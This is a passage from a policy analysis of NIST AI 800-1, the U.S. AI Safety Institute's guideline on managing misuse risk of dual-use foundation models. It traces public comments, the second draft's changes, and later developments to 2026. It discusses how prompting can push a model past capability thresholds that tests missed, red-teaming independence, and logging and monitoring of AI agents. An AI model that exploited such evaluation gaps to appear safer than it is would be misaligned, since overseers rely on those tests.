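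Because measurement was so poor, any number from the government would have been partly arbitrary, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the choice to developers. But a company might then raise its limit when a promising model exceeds it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute made this unnecessarily easy. Practice 2.1 tells developers to refine their thresholds continuously and gives an increase in expected benefits as one reason to do so. A company could therefore follow the guideline while accepting more risk because it had become more optimistic about the model's usefulness.

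A threshold is also of little use if the test results are unreliable. Stanford HAI warned that tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it after release. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answers considerably without changing its weights. Stanford also cited research in which changing only the prompt's format shifted a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. A model that scores well below a developer's limit with one prompt might exceed it with another.

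AISI had told developers to account for attackers who have the weights and can connect the model to other tools. Stanford HAI wanted developers to account for every such way of improving a model, including better prompts, and to repeat their risk assessments after release. This seems right, because new prompting methods require almost no resources from attackers and also work on hosted models.

Stanford HAI's other main concern was whether outsiders could check test results. AISI asked developers to describe each test in enough detail to reproduce it, but didn't specify which details to include. Of 14 major developers in a May 2024 transparency index, only three ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. Stanford wanted AISI to list what developers should report, such as the prompts, the model's settings and how they prepared the data, and to encourage them to release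 test code and data where possible. It also wanted developers to disclose any overlap between the training data and the test questions, since a model that has already seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

Even a reproducible test covers only what the developer chose to examine, so Stanford HAI wanted AISI to do more for independent evaluators. It supported the draft's promise of legal protection for good-faith researchers, but wanted developers to explain what counts as good faith, justify any action against a researcher's account, and provide a way to appeal. Without these safeguards, researchers may avoid the most revealing tests for fear of losing access.

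SIIA worried about too much disclosure. It said detailed reports on a model's risks and defences could serve as "a roadmap for malicious behavior", and that fear of legal liability might make companies hesitate to release models at all. Stanford recognised part of the problem and suggested partial disclosure, for example publishing the code that turns test questions into prompts while withholding proprietary data. This approach is better at protecting trade secrets than the public, since even a partial account of a biological weapons test might help an attacker. AISI's proposal to give fuller information to independent recipients suits such cases better, provided they can report a developer's failings without publishing the dangerous details.

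## The second draft and what followed, 2025 to 2026

AISI published the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the executive order behind it was rescinded. The draft is almost three times as long as the first, mainly because of three new appendices. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) gave the public until 15 March to respond.

NIST credited commenters as a group and didn't say who had asked for which change. Several commenters wanted the same changes, so a match between the new text and PAI's published views doesn't show that PAI's comments had any effect.

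### Guidance for the rest of the value chain

In the first draft, AISI had written that other parties were "not the focus". In the second, the U.S. AI Safety Institute still concentrates on initial developers but adds a short section for eight other groups:

- suppliers of computing power
- hosting platforms
- companies that adapt, build on or deploy models
- distribution platforms such as app stores
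- outside evaluators and auditors
- academics
- government agencies
- users and the public

AISI suggests that hosting platforms monitor for misuse, report it, and adopt terms of service that reduce it. A start-up that builds a letter-writing service on someone else's model would begin with the developer's disclosures, then focus particularly on the objectives on safeguards and monitoring.

This is useful but thin. Initial developers get numbered practices, each with recommendations and examples of documents that could show they followed it. The other groups get one paragraph each, mostly about what they "can" do, and no example documents, so a customer would have little documentation to ask the start-up for.

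The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, SIIA, Stanford HAI, the AI Alliance, Mozilla and CDT had all wanted something similar. Mozilla had asked AISI to state which actors each practice was for. AISI instead told most groups of actors which objectives to read. It also acknowledged that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, another of Mozilla's concerns, but didn't say which practices a small team could skip.

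PAI's influence is easiest to see in the list of actors, though it came through PAI's value-chain report. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) cites the report as one of three sources for the list, which closely resembles PAI's but leaves out data providers as a separate group and adds academics and government agencies. However, AISI had already cited the same report in July 2024, before anyone had commented.

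### Open models and marginal risk

The first draft already asked developers to compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use. In the second, AISI calls this marginal risk and makes it part of the scope, applying the guideline to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The AI Alliance had asked for the NTIA's marginal-risk standard, and AISI cites the NTIA's report in that passage.

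The change matters most for a model that is dangerous but not unusual, such as one that helps with cyberattacks no more than its rivals do. Its developer could now argue that the model adds almost no risk and therefore needs few precautions under the guideline. PAI's own classification would probably have led to a similar result.

The weakness is that risk can build up in small steps. Ten successive models might each be only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. AISI tells developers to update their assessments as circumstances change, but updating doesn't solve the problem if the baseline rises too.

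Several smaller edits make the guideline easier for open developers to follow:

- **Theft:** AISI added "if necessary" to the title of the objective on protecting models. A developer first assesses whether unauthorised access would significantly increase the risk. This largely answers the AI Alliance's worry that the objective implied all models should be closed.
- **Release:** AISI no longer tells developers to widen access "only when" they have adequately managed the risk, a condition that SIIA had thought might be impossible for open developers. If safeguards fall short, the developer considers changing or delaying the release. The first draft also mentioned cancelling it.
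- **Monitoring:** AISI now suggests that open developers collect reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms against versions of a model designed for it. For cyberattacks, it adds forums, news reports and security advisories as sources. PAI and the AI Alliance had both proposed similar methods.
- **Staged release:** AISI suggests offering a model through an API to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. This extends the first draft's advice to widen access gradually.

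### Thresholds and outside scrutiny

AISI also removed the requirement to set risk thresholds, a change NIST didn't mention in its list of key updates. Under the first draft, a developer would decide how much risk it found unacceptable and write this down. Under the second, it would match dangerous capabilities to safeguards and explain why the safeguards are adequate. It should still record at release that the risk was within its "risk tolerances", but AISI no longer asks it to document those tolerances in advance.

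SIIA had complained that a developer's own risk tolerance was a subjective benchmark. The benchmark is still subjective, and outsiders will now find it harder to tell whether a developer has changed it. AISI still accepts higher expected benefits as a reason for tolerating more risk.

The second draft also has weaker provisions for independent scrutiny. In the first draft, AISI wanted developers to give detailed information to recipients who were independent and free to expose failings. It now recommends sharing the information with other developers, downstream companies and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate". AISI had also told developers to rely on independent outsiders for red-teaming, but it now treats independence as one factor to consider when choosing a red team.

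Abbate and Lekas had raised SIIA's fear that disclosures could help attackers. Independent recipients could have kept the details confidential, so this fear doesn't justify dropping them.

Stanford HAI got more of what it wanted on testing. AISI now asks developers to document their prompts, model settings and data preparation, and to get the best performance they can from a model by adjusting prompts, adding tools or retraining it. It also asks them to publish the results of tests after release. But AISI didn't define "good faith" for outside researchers or give them a way to appeal if a company suspends their accounts.

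SIIA had asked AISI to label practices "aspirational" if they lacked technical guidance. AISI acknowledged in a footnote that some objectives may not be achievable with current science, and that in those cases the practices mainly help developers make progress. It also deleted "aspirational" from its definition of an objective, which makes this limitation easier to miss.

### The scope of harms

The guideline still covers only deliberate misuse. AISI dropped the sentence that excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination by name, and now says more generally that the document doesn't address every important risk. CDT had objected to the exclusions in 2024, and MIRI had raised accidental harms, which a footnote still excludes.

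One small exception is in the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, where AISI suggests that developers may also assess unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise. This is close to what PAI calls "reckless use", but the suggestion is only one sentence in a 16-page appendix.

The Center for Data Innovation had asked for a way to report incidents after release. The first draft already included incident databases and an internal process for employees' concerns, and AISI has now opened that process to the public. The center had also wanted guidance on misuse that spreads from one AI agent to another. The cyber appendix discusses agents, but mainly the danger that an attacker could use them to automate an entire operation.

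### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

The AI Alliance had wanted NIST to identify the main areas of risk and provide a framework for measuring misuse, and SIIA had asked for more technical guidance. The new appendices partly meet both groups' requests. AISI had another reason to write them, since a presidential memorandum of October 2024 required it to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models.

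For chemical and biological misuse, AISI first describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer then considers which barriers the model might lower. These can be technical, such as laboratory skill; operational, such as equipment and money; or motivational, such as the belief that an attack would be too difficult.

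AISI considers "uplift studies" generally more reliable than expert judgement alone. In these studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. AISI advises paying particular attention to the best performers, because a few unusually successful novices could pose a serious risk even if the average improvement is modest.

Laboratory studies are expensive, so AISI also offers a cheaper method. If researchers have already tested one model in a laboratory, and a new model does much worse than that one on questions about laboratory problems, the new model's developer might conclude that its risk is manageable. This would help small teams if they could see the earlier results, but AISI suggests that some risk estimates may be suitable to share only with a limited group.

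The appendix recommends different levels of access for different capabilities. Help with planning experiments might require a basic identity check, while hands-on laboratory assistance might also require proof that the user belongs to an institution. These checks work only for hosted models. AISI would put much tighter restrictions on capabilities with almost no legitimate use.

According to the cyber appendix, a model could make attacks worse by automating slow work, helping attackers use more effective techniques, or making attacks possible for people who couldn't carry them out before. AISI suggests giving verified defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, so they can fix some before attackers find them. It warns that organisations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems no longer receive any.

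A harder problem is that a security researcher and a criminal may make the same request. Both might ask a model to probe a website for flaws, and the request alone may not show which of them has permission. AISI acknowledges this but has no general solution.

Both appendices include a note that some of their section numbers and cross-references may not match the main text. AISI probably finished them in a hurry.

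### The response in March 2025

The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) called the draft "a marked improvement" and recognised several of its own themes, especially the advice for other actors in the value chain. It also welcomed fuller guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) also noted several changes in line with the group's earlier feedback.

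CDT now accepted that one document couldn't cover every kind of risk, but didn't want leaving some out to discourage developers from dealing with those. It made three further requests.

The first request was for independent experts, including social scientists, to help write threat profiles, design tests and serve on red teams. A company's employees have an interest in the result, and a criminologist may know more than an engineer about how a fraud ring would use a model. This request concerns independence, which AISI had weakened between the two drafts.

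CDT also wanted AISI to explain the purpose of each document it recommended, and it wanted developers to consult the people who would use each one. A safety record for a company's engineers needs different details from a report for the public. CDT suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set standards for these documents, which would give the platforms a more definite role than AISI had given them.

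CDT's last request was to protect the privacy of users, who may type medical or financial details into a chatbot. It didn't want developers to read conversations indiscriminately in the search for misuse. It recommended methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information, and at least one major company had begun to develop them. These methods can reveal a pattern of misuse, but the company may still need to identify an account to stop the misuse.

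There is no known PAI comment on the second draft, though PAI's incomplete lists of submissions can't rule one out.

### What became of the guideline

The consultation continued despite the rescission of Executive Order 14110. AISI had also based the second draft on the National AI Initiative Act and the October 2024 memorandum, and NIST's website still carried an invitation to comment in February 2025. But the guideline lost its link to the order's compulsory reporting of red-team results.

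AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in 2025 and remains part of NIST. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research on commercial AI.

As of December 2026, NIST is not known to have finished, replaced or formally withdrawn AI 800-1. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) described the guideline as active in August 2025. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that NIST listed it among existing guidance when requesting information on AI agents in January 2026. NIST was therefore still referring people to the guideline a year after the second draft, but this doesn't show that anyone was working on it.

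CAISI's next guideline, AI 800-2, was much narrower. CAISI asked for comments on it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published on 30 January 2026. The guideline covers how to choose standard automated tests, run them and report the results. Such tests are only one part of the measurement that AISI had wanted, and a developer could run them well without deciding how much risk to accept. CAISI said it expected to cover other kinds of evaluation later. It didn't plan to publish the comments, so the public may never learn whether PAI sent any.

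NIST's work with outside organisations also moved towards measurement and adoption. The AI Safety Institute Consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, and its new priorities include innovation and promoting American AI. Misuse remains part of its work, since NIST is restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, but the other five groups deal mainly with evaluation, documentation and the limitations of generative AI.

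### PAI's comments on AI agents

PAI did respond to NIST's request for comments on AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or changing files. More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam list PAI among those that considered standards for logging and monitoring agents underdeveloped. If an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, for example, its owner may need a record of the instructions it received and the steps it took to tell whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary mistake.

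PAI answered questions about threats, security practices, assessment and wider policy. It didn't answer the questions on limiting and monitoring the environments in which agents run, although its point about logging is closely related.

NIST has since summarised all the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need to be adapted. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.
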